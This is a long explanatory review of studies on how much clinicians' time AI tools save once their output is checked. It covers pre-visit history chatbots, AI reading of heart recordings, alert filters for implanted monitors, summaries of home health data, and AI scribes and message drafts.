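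Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors did not directly adopt the AI's output. Basu considers it much weaker evidence, because failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none. A direct test would record whether each doctor accepted, changed or rejected the AI's diagnosis.

The researchers had the doctors read the reports on the patient's phone to prevent copying into the notes, which weakens the result further. The test therefore provides little evidence of what doctors would do with a report they could paste into the record. Tao and colleagues suggest that hospitals might use the reports as templates for clinical notes, which would save doctors some writing but also remove the barrier to copying.

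The test could also miss doctors who relied heavily on the AI. If a doctor accepted every diagnosis PreA suggested but would have reached nearly all of them anyway, the notes would look normal. This reliance would make a difference only in the few cases where PreA was wrong, and a program that looks for general patterns in a few hundred notes would probably not detect it.

A second analysis compared PreA's reports with the notes doctors later wrote about the same patients. The reports and notes agreed on 65.8% of histories, 66.7% of diagnoses and 70.7% of test orders. They disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the doctor had left that part of the note blank. Excluding the blank sections, agreement was above 90%.

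This agreement doesn't establish that the AI was right, because the doctors had read its report before writing their notes and may have followed it. The researchers could have tested for this influence by having PreA question some of the control patients too and withholding those reports from the doctors. If the withheld reports had agreed with the notes just as often, influence would be an unlikely explanation.

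Expert raters also scored the reports well above the doctors' notes, for example 4.49 against 2.49 out of 5 for diagnosis. Basu points out that this comparison included the blank notes, and that a doctor with three minutes per patient writes notes for a different purpose. The reports may therefore have scored higher because they were more complete, not because they were more correct.

The trial had no safety outcome. The researchers did not check the diagnoses against a reference standard or count repeat visits or patients who came to harm. Basu wants future trials to count how often the AI leaves out an important finding, invents one or draws the doctor towards its own diagnosis. A hospital would also need those counts to judge the doctors' review. Nobody can say what share of PreA's faulty reports the doctors caught without knowing how many there were.

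### What a doctor can check in 15 seconds

A doctor reading at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute gets through about 60 words in 15 seconds. That might cover the main complaint and the suggested diagnoses, but probably not the family history, the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the recommended tests as well. Fifteen seconds also leaves no time to compare the report with the patient's original answers. g-AMIE's reviewers missed serious problems even though they spent minutes on each case.

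The review times also varied little. Their standard deviation was 0.08 minutes, or about five seconds, so most reviews probably lasted between 10 and 20 seconds. Consultation times varied far more, with a standard deviation of 2.25 minutes. The doctors seem to have glanced at nearly every report for about the same time, because the review times should have varied more if they had studied the complicated reports closely and skimmed the simple ones.

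A specialist who only glances at the report may still notice that it describes the wrong patient, that a suggested diagnosis makes no sense for someone of that age, or that a symptom needs urgent attention. But even a careful reader would miss Ruth's cold remedy, because the chatbot never asked about it.

Asking Ruth what medicines she takes might reveal it in a few seconds. With PreA, the consultation was therefore the real check, and the 15 seconds of reading only helped the doctor decide what to ask. This is reasonable if the doctor does ask, but risky if the doctor saves time by skipping questions that the report seems to have answered. The trial did not record which questions the doctors skipped.

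Doctors may not prefer shorter reports, even though they would be easier to read in full. *PCP-Bot* (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice chatbot that prepares summaries before primary care visits. Clinicians rated its longer summaries as more useful and more comprehensive, although the correlation was modest (0.39). The visits were simulated, and clinicians with patients waiting might view the extra length less favorably.

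### What it costs to have a doctor watch every chat

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Its doctors were not specialists, but they had the same task of reading an AI-taken history before a visit. One hundred patients with a new, non-emergency problem chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients. Replies then became too slow, so the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

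Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients which conditions might explain their symptoms. A frightening or falsely reassuring suggestion would reach the patient before any doctor could correct it, so this version needed closer supervision. Seven internal medicine specialists took turns watching the chats live by screen share. They were to stop a chat if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient, if the AI's statements could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After each chat, they spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

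The supervisors did not stop any chats, but they added something on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The correction could have waited for the appointment, but the questions about symptoms could not have waited five days, even though the patient turned out not to have an emergency.

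None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, which is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If all 1,452 urgent care visits at the practice during the study had included a chat, a 3% rate would mean stopping more than 40 of them. The patients were also relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help with their mental health. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which probably discouraged them from testing the AI's limits.

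Brodeur and colleagues describe this supervision as "resource intensive". In the PreA trial, PreA saved doctors about 1.1 minutes per patient, and each chat lasted about 3.5 minutes. If a doctor had watched each chat in full, doctors would have spent about 2.4 minutes more per patient than without PreA. A supervisor would have to follow at least four chats at once for doctors to save any time overall, and would presumably notice less in each.

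The supervision also limited who could take part. Screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, so people who had only a phone could not join. Supervisors had to help some patients with passwords, microphones and screen permissions before the chat could begin. More than half of the practice's urgent care visits were by people over 60, but the participants tended to be younger. Supervisors noted that older participants often needed longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

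Live supervision is easier to justify as a temporary measure in early studies. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's own account of the work, describes it as one way to maximise safety and mentions review after the chat as an alternative. Without a live supervisor, a hospital depends much more on the doctor who receives the transcript, and that doctor may not read it.

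### Reports that arrive but go unread

The researchers sent each patient's doctor a transcript of the chat, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Doctors returned post-visit surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. In 16 of the surveys (27%), they said they had not had a chance to look at the material before the visit.

The true share of unread reports could be anywhere from 16% to 55%, because nobody knows whether the doctors read the material in the other 38 cases. It would be 16% if they read it in all of them and 55% if they read it in none. The higher figure is unlikely, but a doctor who was too busy to fill in a short survey may also have been too busy to read a transcript.

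Much of the problem was how the chats reached doctors. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's electronic health record, so research staff had to store each chat securely and then email it to the doctor. This took time, and the email did not appear where doctors normally look when they prepare for a visit. Some doctors complained that it arrived at a different time from their usual preparation, so they reviewed the same patient more than once, which can add to preparation time instead of saving it.

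When a patient was due to see a resident (a doctor still in specialist training), the researchers emailed the report only to the resident. They did not email the senior doctor who oversaw the treatment plan, because they could not predict which senior doctor would be on duty. A quarter of the patients had appointments with residents, and in those cases the senior doctor may have known only what the resident chose to pass on.

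Brodeur and colleagues expect a link to the health record to make delivery more efficient. It should solve the problem of late emails, and it could let doctors read the AI's history along with the rest of the chart. But doctors would have no more time to read, and they already have to review the record's test results, letters and messages in the same few minutes.

Doctors using PreA received each report on the phone of the patient in front of them. This made the report hard to overlook and meant they didn't have to prepare for the same patient twice. But the researchers also asked them to rate every report, which gave them a reason to open it that they would not have in ordinary practice. A hospital that adopts such a tool should record how often its doctors open the reports and how long they keep them open.

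An unread report can be worse than no report, because a patient who has described a problem to a chatbot may assume that the doctor knows about it and leave out something important during the visit. Neither study examined whether this happens. Doctors could easily prevent it by telling patients at the start of the visit whether they have read the chat.

### From gathering information to verifying it

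The doctors who did read AMIE's material were mostly positive about it. In the remaining 44 surveys, they found it helpful for preparing for the visit in 75% and unhelpful in 9%. In 64% they agreed that they trusted the information, in 32% they were neutral, and in one survey they disagreed. In 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit.

The opinions from these 44 visits are not independent, because just 11 senior doctors were due to see 62 of the 100 patients. A few enthusiasts could have had a large effect on the results. The patients had also just spoken to the supervising doctor, who had cleared up any errors and answered their questions, and that conversation may be part of the reason they were well prepared.

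The doctors called the material helpful in 33 cases and said they trusted it in 28, so in at least five cases they found it helpful without saying they trusted it. These answers are consistent, because a doctor can use an unproven history as a list of things to ask about.

In interviews, ten of the doctors said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it verifying what AMIE had gathered, which left more room for advice and discussion. They compared its histories to those of a third-year medical student. After a student has seen a patient, a senior doctor goes back over the important points before acting on them, but does not take the whole history again.

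A doctor who checks an AI-taken history by asking "So the pain started on Tuesday?" will mostly hear "yes" and will rarely uncover a problem that the AI missed. An open question such as "What brings you in?" takes longer but may bring up something new. In the Boston study, two patients' chats with AMIE revealed that they had come about something other than the reason on their chart. A doctor who only confirmed the details of the original complaint might not have found this out.

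The supervising doctors worried about anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first explanation one hears. AMIE's most likely diagnosis matched the final one in 55 of 98 cases (56%), so a doctor who considered only that diagnosis would often be wrong. The final diagnosis appeared somewhere on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%), which makes the list a good starting point, but in the other ten the doctor had to think of something AMIE had not suggested.

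Brodeur and colleagues examined the probabilities that AMIE assigned to its own diagnoses during the chats, and found that its final confidence did not distinguish good lists from bad ones. Its confidence rose as a conversation went on, whether or not AMIE was heading towards the right answer. If a clinic had told its doctors to read closely only the lists AMIE was unsure about, they would have skimmed many of the wrong ones.

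Every patient in the Boston study used AMIE, so it cannot show whether verifying a history is faster or safer than gathering one. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that, without a comparison group, it also cannot show how much AMIE improves on the usual workflow. Randomised trials can answer these questions. Chen (2025) registered another such trial, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, at a Chinese hospital. It gives some patients a chatbot before their visit and measures the effect on doctors' decisions as well as their time.

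## Reviewing recordings from heart monitors and wearables

Few patients can tell whether they were in atrial fibrillation overnight, so someone has to check the recording. Technicians have usually done this for two-week recordings. In a comparison on 14,606 recordings, AI working alone missed far fewer serious rhythm problems than technicians did, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms. AI filters also reduce the number of alerts from implanted heart monitors, though researchers have mostly estimated the staff time saved rather than measured it.

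### How two weeks of heartbeats become a report

Ruth's patch recording would normally pass through three stages. Software marks each heartbeat by its sharp main spike (the QRS complex) and labels stretches that look abnormal. A technician checks the labels, and a physician reads the resulting report.

*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians at an American testing service reviewed the whole recording and verified every event the software had detected. They relabelled noise and loose electrodes, looked at each moment when the patient had reported a symptom, and inspected the fastest and slowest heart rates. They then chose the episodes for the physician's report.

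Sometimes a technician is the last person to read a heart recording. In the screening trial described in *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, technicians at the monitoring company iRhythm reviewed the findings of the company's algorithm, and the researchers who received the reports relied on that review.

The technician therefore removes false alarms before the physician sees them, and looks for problems that the software did not label. Without a technician, the physician has to dismiss the false alarms, and no human sees the parts of the recording that the AI did not flag. If the AI misses an episode in Ruth's two weeks, probably nobody will find it. Hospitals are interested in working without technicians because technicians are scarce. According to Lund University's *AI is better than humans at analysing long-term ECG recordings*, patients in some places wait many months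 for monitoring.

### How DeepRhythmAI compared with technicians

Johnson and colleagues tested DeepRhythmAI (version 3.1), a model from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics. The recordings came from American patients between 2016 and 2019 and lasted 14 days on average. During their routine work, 167 certified technicians had already analysed these recordings using older software. The researchers then ran the AI on the same raw data.

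They also needed a reference standard, but experts could not reread all 211,010 days of recordings, so a program selected 5,235 strips of 34 seconds each. The AI, the technicians or both had reported an arrhythmia in most of these strips. Seventeen panels of three experts, mainly cardiologists, labelled the strips beat by beat without knowing why the program had selected them. Each expert worked alone first, and the panel then settled any disagreements.

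The main results concern five "critical" arrhythmias. The study counted a miss only if the AI or the technician overlooked every episode of that arrhythmia in the patient's recording, because one correctly labelled episode is usually enough for a diagnosis.

| Arrhythmia | Missed per 1,000 patients: AI | Missed per 1,000 patients: technicians | Findings that were real: AI | Findings that were real: technicians |
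|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 1.1 | 12.0 | 82% | 89% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia, 30 seconds or more | 1.6 | 20.6 | 71% | 66% |
| Pause in the heartbeat, 3.5 seconds or more | 0.0 | 5.6 | 66% | 91% |
| Complete heart block | 0.3 | 3.8 | 51% | 76% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 0.1 | 2.5 | 27% | 68% |
| All five | 3.2 | 44.3 | 71% | 83% |

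The AI missed fewer cases of every type of arrhythmia than the technicians did. Almost half of the arrhythmias the technicians missed were supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that is often less dangerous than the others. But they also missed atrial fibrillation in about one in ten patients who had it, and complete heart block, in which the heart's upper and lower chambers beat independently, in nearly half.

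The AI was most often wrong when it reported ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers that can be life-threatening. Nearly three in four of these findings were false. A cardiologist who keeps dismissing false alarms of this kind may become slower to respond to a real one.

Johnson, McIntyre and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of indication-relevant and incidental arrhythmias on ambulatory ECG recordings*, checked whether the extra arrhythmias in the same patients were related to their symptoms. Among those monitored for a suspected fast or irregular rhythm, the AI detected 221 relevant arrhythmias per 1,000 recordings and the technicians 142. Among those monitored for fainting or dizziness, the figures were 115 and 64. But the definition of "relevant" was broad and included rhythms that often need no treatment. Neither analysis shows how many patients would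 have received different care.

The study compared two kinds of software as well as technicians with AI, because the technicians had used an older program that matched beats to templates. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a different program might have changed their results. A technician using DeepRhythmAI might miss as little as the AI does alone and remove many of its false alarms. The study did not test this combination, which would cost more than AI alone but might suit a hospital that already employs technicians.

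The true miss rates for both the AI and the technician are probably somewhat higher, because the sample could not include arrhythmias that neither detected. This would not change which of them did better.

Medicalgorithmics made the AI and the recorder used in the study, curated the data, provided statistical analysis and paid Johnson consulting fees. Current and former employees wrote the program that selected the strips. However, Johnson designed the study before receiving the fees, the steering committee included no company employees, and the expert panels worked blind. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the large difference in misses, but an independent group should repeat the test before hospitals remove their technicians.

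They should also repeat it on their own devices. DeepRhythmAI analysed signals from a two-lead recorder, but many watches and patches record only one lead. El-Medany and colleagues describe a model for detecting weak pumping of the heart. The model lost accuracy when researchers moved it from hospital ECGs to an Apple Watch and another portable device. Retraining it on each device recovered part of the lost accuracy on the watch and most of it on the other device.

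### What the extra false alarms buy

Johnson and colleagues report 12 false events per 1,000 patient-days for the AI and 5 for the technicians. At these rates, if 1,000 patients each wore a monitor for 14 days, the AI would send physicians about 168 false events and the technicians about 70.

Missed arrhythmias fall by about 41 per 1,000 patients, from 44.3 to 3.2, while false events rise by 98. Physicians would therefore dismiss two or three more false events for each additional arrhythmia they learn about.

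This is only a rough estimate. The rates of 12 and 5 are medians, and the values varied widely. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the values, was 6 to 74 for the AI and 2 to 153 for the technicians, so a clinic's total could be much higher than the medians suggest. The false-event rates also come from an analysis that ignored cases where one critical arrhythmia was mistaken for another, since the physician would have seen those strips anyway. With those cases also left out of the misses, the rates were 2.3 per 1,000 for the AI and 39.4 for the technicians, which makes the gain 37 arrhythmias instead of 41.

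Johnson and colleagues did not time physicians as they read the AI's reports. Dismissing the 98 extra false events would take a physician just over an hour and a half at one minute each, or about 18 hours at 11 minutes each. Either is probably much less time than technicians need to review 1,000 two-week recordings, but cardiologists' time is more expensive and harder to get.

The estimate also leaves out milder arrhythmias. For runs of ventricular tachycardia shorter than ten seconds, 59% of the AI's findings were real, compared with 85% of the technicians'. A physician who also wants these reported would have more false findings to dismiss.

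The researchers accepted this trade-off deliberately. Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025), in their essay *Behind the paper*, argue that a missed arrhythmia may never be discovered, while the cardiologist who receives a false alarm can correct it. This is a good argument as long as the cardiologist looks at the strip. If a busy cardiologist accepts a false finding of atrial fibrillation, the patient may start an unnecessary blood thinner and risk bleeding. Technicians used to read the recordings too and could prevent this.

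### Alerts from implanted monitors

Some patients need monitoring for much longer than two weeks. An implantable loop recorder, about a third the size of an AAA battery, sits under the skin for up to three years. It sends a recording to the clinic when it detects a possible arrhythmia or the patient reports a symptom. Many of the automatic alerts are false, often because of noise or extra beats.

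Medtronic, which makes insertable heart monitors, offers a filter called AccuRhythm AI. It examines alerts for atrial fibrillation and pauses, and hides from clinic staff those it classifies as false. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) reports that in validation tests the filter removed 88.2% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation and kept 99.2% of the true ones. For pauses, it removed 97.4% of false alerts and kept all the true ones.

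Katapadi and colleagues then compared 6,109 patients whose monitors had the filter with 13,211 whose monitors did not, at 140 American clinics between 2022 and 2024. They counted "nonactionable" alerts, those that were false, repeated or about an arrhythmia the clinic already knew of. A clinic with 600 patients would receive 2,110 of these alerts a year with the filter and 5,078 without it. They estimated that its staff would spend 397 hours a year on them instead of 956.

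The filter may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison was not randomised and the patients without the filter had other monitor models, many from other manufacturers. The reduction was about 50%, rather than 58.5%, when the comparison included only Medtronic's own unfiltered monitors. Medtronic paid the journal's open-access fee and employed two of the researchers, and two others owned shares in the company that supplied the data.

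A Scottish study, *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), followed the same 445 patients at four hospitals before and after the health service switched on AccuRhythm in May 2025. The number of alerts that staff had to view fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509.

The AI caused only part of this fall. It hid 1,007 alerts, or 29% of those that would otherwise have reached the staff. The rest of the fall came from 745 fewer alerts occurring in the second period. Alexander and colleagues describe the two periods as 12 months each, but their paper appeared in April 2026, less than a year after the AI was switched on. A second period of just under ten months would be enough to explain that difference. The 29% is therefore a better estimate of the filter's effect than the 41%.

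They estimated that hiding the 1,007 alerts saved between 185 and 218 hours of staff time a year. Scaled up to 600 patients, that is roughly 250 to 290 hours, about half of the American estimate.

Both estimates may be too high. Instead of timing their own staff, both groups multiplied the number of alerts by published review times of 11 to 13 minutes, which is a long time to spend on an obvious false alarm. *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* (Fitzgerald, May and colleagues, 2026) recorded staff time for 50 Australian patients with remote monitoring and 50 who came to the clinic instead. Over about a year, staff spent an average of 33 minutes on each remotely monitored patient and 29 minutes on each clinic patient.

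One of the remotely monitored patients sent 1,941 transmissions. At 11.3 minutes each, these would have taken 366 hours to review, but the staff spent less than 30 hours on all 50 patients. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that many noisy traces took only a few seconds to review. They did not count time spent on letters and scheduling, which may account for some of the difference from the published times. Still, a filter that removes mostly obvious false alarms will save less time than one would expect from the number of alerts it removes.

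In the trial, remote monitoring took more of the physician's time than clinic visits did if the physician handled all the transmissions, but no more if a technician handled them and raised only the concerning ones. Patients monitored remotely spent 23 minutes on follow-up instead of more than four hours, and received a diagnosis on the day of the event instead of about 40 days later.

A filter that removed every false alert would still leave the true ones, which can take longer to handle. *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm* (2025) describes a clinic that used implanted devices to detect worsening heart failure. Each patient had only about one new alert a year, but handling the alerts took staff the equivalent of 1,131 hours a year per 1,000 patients, or more than an hour per patient.

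Filters can also hide a real arrhythmia. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* (2026) cites studies in which several manufacturers' filters removed 41.6% to 72.6% of false alerts and kept 95.6% to 99.4% of true alerts for atrial fibrillation and similar rhythms. A filter that keeps 95.6% of true alerts hides more than four in every 100. AccuRhythm always lets some alerts through, such as those linked to symptoms or to atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour. Another manufacturer, Biotronik, uses AI to label doubtful episodes and leaves them visible, which is safer but saves less work.

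Neither Katapadi and colleagues nor Alexander and colleagues checked whether the filter had hidden anything important. A hospital could check this by having a technician review a sample of the hidden alerts.

Clinics can also reduce alerts without AI. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) describes a Helsinki hospital that turned off every type of alert it considered clinically irrelevant. In Scotland, 7% of the patients, or about 31 people, produced more than 90% of the alerts. Adjusting the settings on their devices might have saved as much work as the filter did.

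### Watches and other devices at home

Patients with implanted monitors usually have a clinic that expects their data, but people whose watch detects an irregular pulse may not know whom to ask. El-Medany and colleagues report that in the Apple Heart Study, more than half of the people who received an irregular pulse notification contacted a healthcare provider, and over a third were advised to have more tests. At the Mayo Clinic, most patients who came in after an abnormal watch reading had tests, but only a minority had a heart condition that needed action.

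Filters that remove poor-quality recordings have reduced false alerts for atrial fibrillation from portable devices by about 22% to 25%. El-Medany and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure how this affects clinicians' review time. They also point out that a more sensitive device can increase the workload by detecting abnormalities that do not matter.

Accurate devices can still create a lot of work. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery* (2026), patients recorded their heart rhythm at home for 30 days, and four surgeons and two cardiologists shared the daily review. The devices flagged all 18 episodes of atrial fibrillation that the clinicians found, and the handheld model raised only two false alarms for this condition. But the programme led to 6.5 remote consultations per patient, and the researchers did not record how long these or the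 daily reviews took.

### AI summaries of a year of home data

Watches and home monitors also collect data on exercise, sleep and blood pressure. This data rarely triggers an alarm, so a clinician has to look for patterns over months. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, help with this.

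The participants were 16 professionals in heart rehabilitation and exercise counselling, with an average of nine years' experience. Each reviewed a year of data for six invented patients at risk of heart disease and adjusted a draft exercise plan for each one. They saw charts alone for three patients and the same charts with AI summaries for the other three.

Fifteen of the 16 found the summaries valuable for coping with so much data. Their workload scores on the NASA Task Load Index were slightly lower with the summaries (24.5 against 27.4), but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit. It also had no strict time limits, so it shows little about how the summaries would help in a 20-minute appointment.

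The participants rated their trust in the summaries at 4.27 out of 5 on average. Those who trusted the summaries more also tended to be more confident in the finished exercise plans (a correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect). Pakianathan and colleagues take this as a sign that people who trusted the summaries more also relied on them more. That is possible, but the study did not measure reliance directly, and some people may give high ratings to everything. Average confidence was almost the same with the summaries (4.38) and without them (4.27).

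The summaries changed how people worked. Many participants read the summary first and then looked at particular charts to confirm it, so they could miss whatever the summary left out. One participant said they might skip the raw data altogether when using the study's chatbot, which answered questions about the data.

The researchers later generated 35 summaries with the same model and compared the averages they gave with the data. The median error was 0.5%. But for minutes of moderate and vigorous exercise, the mean error was above 10% and the median 2% to 3%, so a few figures must have been badly wrong. Exercise minutes matter most to someone writing an exercise plan. During the sessions, one participant noticed that a summary described a patient as having high blood pressure when the readings were below the cut-off. The study did not measure how many such errors the other participants missed.

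Several participants feared that colleagues would trust the summaries completely, stop thinking about the data or lose the skill of reading it. Some also said that AI could suggest everyday ways to be more active, but that only trained specialists should prescribe exercise. Two thought the tool would be more useful to general practitioners and others with less training in exercise, who would also find its mistakes harder to spot.

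## How much time generated reports save once they are checked

A draft report is a note, summary or letter that an AI tool writes for a clinician to edit and approve. Drafts often save clinicians a little time, but usually much less than they believe. In a randomised trial of two AI scribes, one saved doctors about 23 seconds per note and the other made no significant difference. A clinician who checks a draft properly has to repeat much of the work of writing it.

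### How to count the time

The time that a draft saves is:

M − (O + R + p × F)

M is the time the clinician would need to write the report by hand. O is the time to open the draft and get oriented, and R is the time to read and check it. The probability that the draft needs a correction is p, and F is the time the correction takes.

Suppose a doctor needs 15 minutes to write a report by hand. Opening an AI-generated draft takes 1 minute and checking it against the patient's record takes 13. One draft in ten needs a correction, which takes 10 minutes. On average, the draft takes the doctor 1 + 13 + 0.1 × 10 = 15 minutes, so it saves no time.

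Faster checking would save this doctor more time than a more accurate AI model. Halving the checking time would save six and a half minutes, even with the same error rate. Eliminating every mistake from the drafts would save only one minute if the doctor still checked everything.

Checking a generated report can take nearly as long as writing one by hand, because typing is often a small part of the work. A doctor who summarises a hospital stay has to read the notes, find the test results and decide what matters. If the AI writes the draft, a doctor who wants to verify all of it still has to do most of that reading. When the draft is about a visit that ended five minutes ago, the doctor can rely on memory instead of doing most of the reading, so checking is quick, but writing the note by hand would be quick too.

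### An accurate report that saved no time

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce checking time by improving the interface. Their tool writes reports telling patients with conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes how well they are following their treatment. It ran on Qwen3-8B, a small language model that newer ones have surpassed.

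For each topic, the model drafts what happened, why it matters and what to do next, and flags missing data. The doctor sees everything on one page, with each passage next to a chart of the readings it describes. The doctor can therefore check a claim such as "the patient's blood pressure rose in March" at a glance and correct it on the spot. The tool also labels each patient as urgent, needing attention or stable. It automatically labels patients as urgent if they have skipped an essential check, such as daily blood pressure readings.

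Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports and rated each one from 1 to 10 on 12 questions. A score of 5 meant the report was on par with their usual practice of writing reports by hand, which typically takes 15 minutes or more. The average score was 4.86, so the physicians thought the reports were about as good as their own. They estimated that they had changed 8.3% of the content. They raised one minor concern, which they corrected, and found no safety-critical problems.

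But the physicians did not think the tool saved them time. Their average score on that question was 4.79, not significantly different from 5. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which physicians check the whole draft, however accurate it is, because they remain professionally and legally responsible for what the patient receives.

The formula makes the result less paradoxical, because accuracy affects only p × F. If rewriting 8.3% of a report takes 8.3% of the time needed to write it, the corrections took just over a minute of the original 15, so a perfect model could have saved the physicians at most that minute. The single page probably reduced O, and the charts should have reduced R, but apparently not by enough for the physicians to notice.

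This study is too small and indirect to establish how much time such reports save. Zhang and colleagues write that review time stayed about the same, but they asked the physicians to rate the time saved instead of measuring it. The three physicians also disagreed, with average scores of 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38, so three other physicians could easily have given a different answer. Of the 24 reports, 14 were about urgent cases, which deserve the closest reading. A clinic whose patients are mostly stable might save more time.

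The safety result is also weak, because even with no safety-critical problems in 24 reports, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Physicians may have read everything because they felt responsible, or because the tool was new to them and they were filling in a questionnaire about its quality. Zhang and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by following the physicians for several months to see whether they began to skim.

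### Visit notes

The best evidence on time comes from ambient scribes, because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or neither. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025, so newer versions may do better.

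The researchers used the electronic record's logs to measure the time spent on each note. With Nabla it fell by 9.5% relative to the control group. With DAX it fell by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla's users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49, a drop of 41 seconds. But doctors without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, so the saving attributable to the scribe was 23 seconds. Comparing only Nabla's users before and after would have nearly doubled the estimated saving.

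A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and saves 23 seconds per note saves less than 8 minutes a day. But the doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, the scribe saved about 78 seconds each time a doctor used it. Using it for every patient might not save that much each time, because the doctors probably chose the visits where they expected it to help.

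A second randomised trial found a larger effect. Clinicians spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on documentation, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, lists the trial as a study of 66 primary care clinicians by Afshar and colleagues, which tested a scribe called Abridge for 24 weeks. The review rates the risk of bias as low for the UCLA trial and as "some concerns" for this one.

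Differences in how often clinicians used the scribes may explain part of the gap. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a multi-site study in which clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits had the largest reductions in documentation time. The study was not randomised, and clinicians whose drafts need little editing have more reason to keep using the tool, so the causation could also run the other way.

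The amount of editing varies widely by physician and specialty. The physicians at Davis changed a median of 9.0% of the words in their AI-written notes, but Taylor and colleagues found that individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat). A hospital that tests an AI scribe only on its family doctors may therefore overestimate how much time its specialists will save.

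Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described cutting repetition and low-value detail, replacing everyday words with medical terms, and rearranging drafts that did not fit the structure of their record system. None of these edits corrects a factual error, so p in the formula is the probability that the clinician wants to change something. It can stay high even when every statement in the draft is true.

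Editing a draft can take as long as writing a note. *For the record*, a review of research on scribes, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The Nabla group at UCLA spent the same amount of time on a whole note before they had a scribe. The simulated notes may have been longer or more complicated, so the comparison is only suggestive. The review also describes a comparison of scribes in which most products required clinicians to copy and paste the draft into the health record. If clinicians edit the text before pasting it, the record's logs will probably not include that time, and the scribe will look faster than it is.

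Scribes save time for the clinician who signs the note, but they may give everyone who later opens the patient's record more to read. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which clinicians with scribes spent modestly less time on documentation but produced longer notes. The formula leaves out this extra reading because it counts only the author's time.

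*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that, across 14 emergency departments, clinicians with a scribe completed notes for admitted patients 3.4 hours earlier. Earlier notes help the ward that receives the patient, but they do not necessarily take less work to produce.

### Replies to patients' messages

Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. Clinicians discard most of these drafts, and the formula leaves out the time lost on them. A clinician who reads a draft and rejects it has spent O and some of R, and still has to write the reply.

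At New York University's hospitals, clinicians started from the AI draft in only 19.4% of cases where the system showed them one. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a saving of 24 seconds. Averaged over all the drafts shown, the saving is less than 5 seconds per draft. If clinicians spent more than about 6 seconds looking at each draft they didn't use, which is barely enough time to read two sentences, they lost the time they had saved. This is a rough calculation from medians.

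Unused drafts may have taken up much more time than this. The researchers could not be sure whether clinicians read them, but according to the trade publication TechTarget, they estimated that reviewing such a draft increased the time spent on a message by about 135%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the system also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. An obvious improvement would be to draft replies only to messages that are likely to need one.

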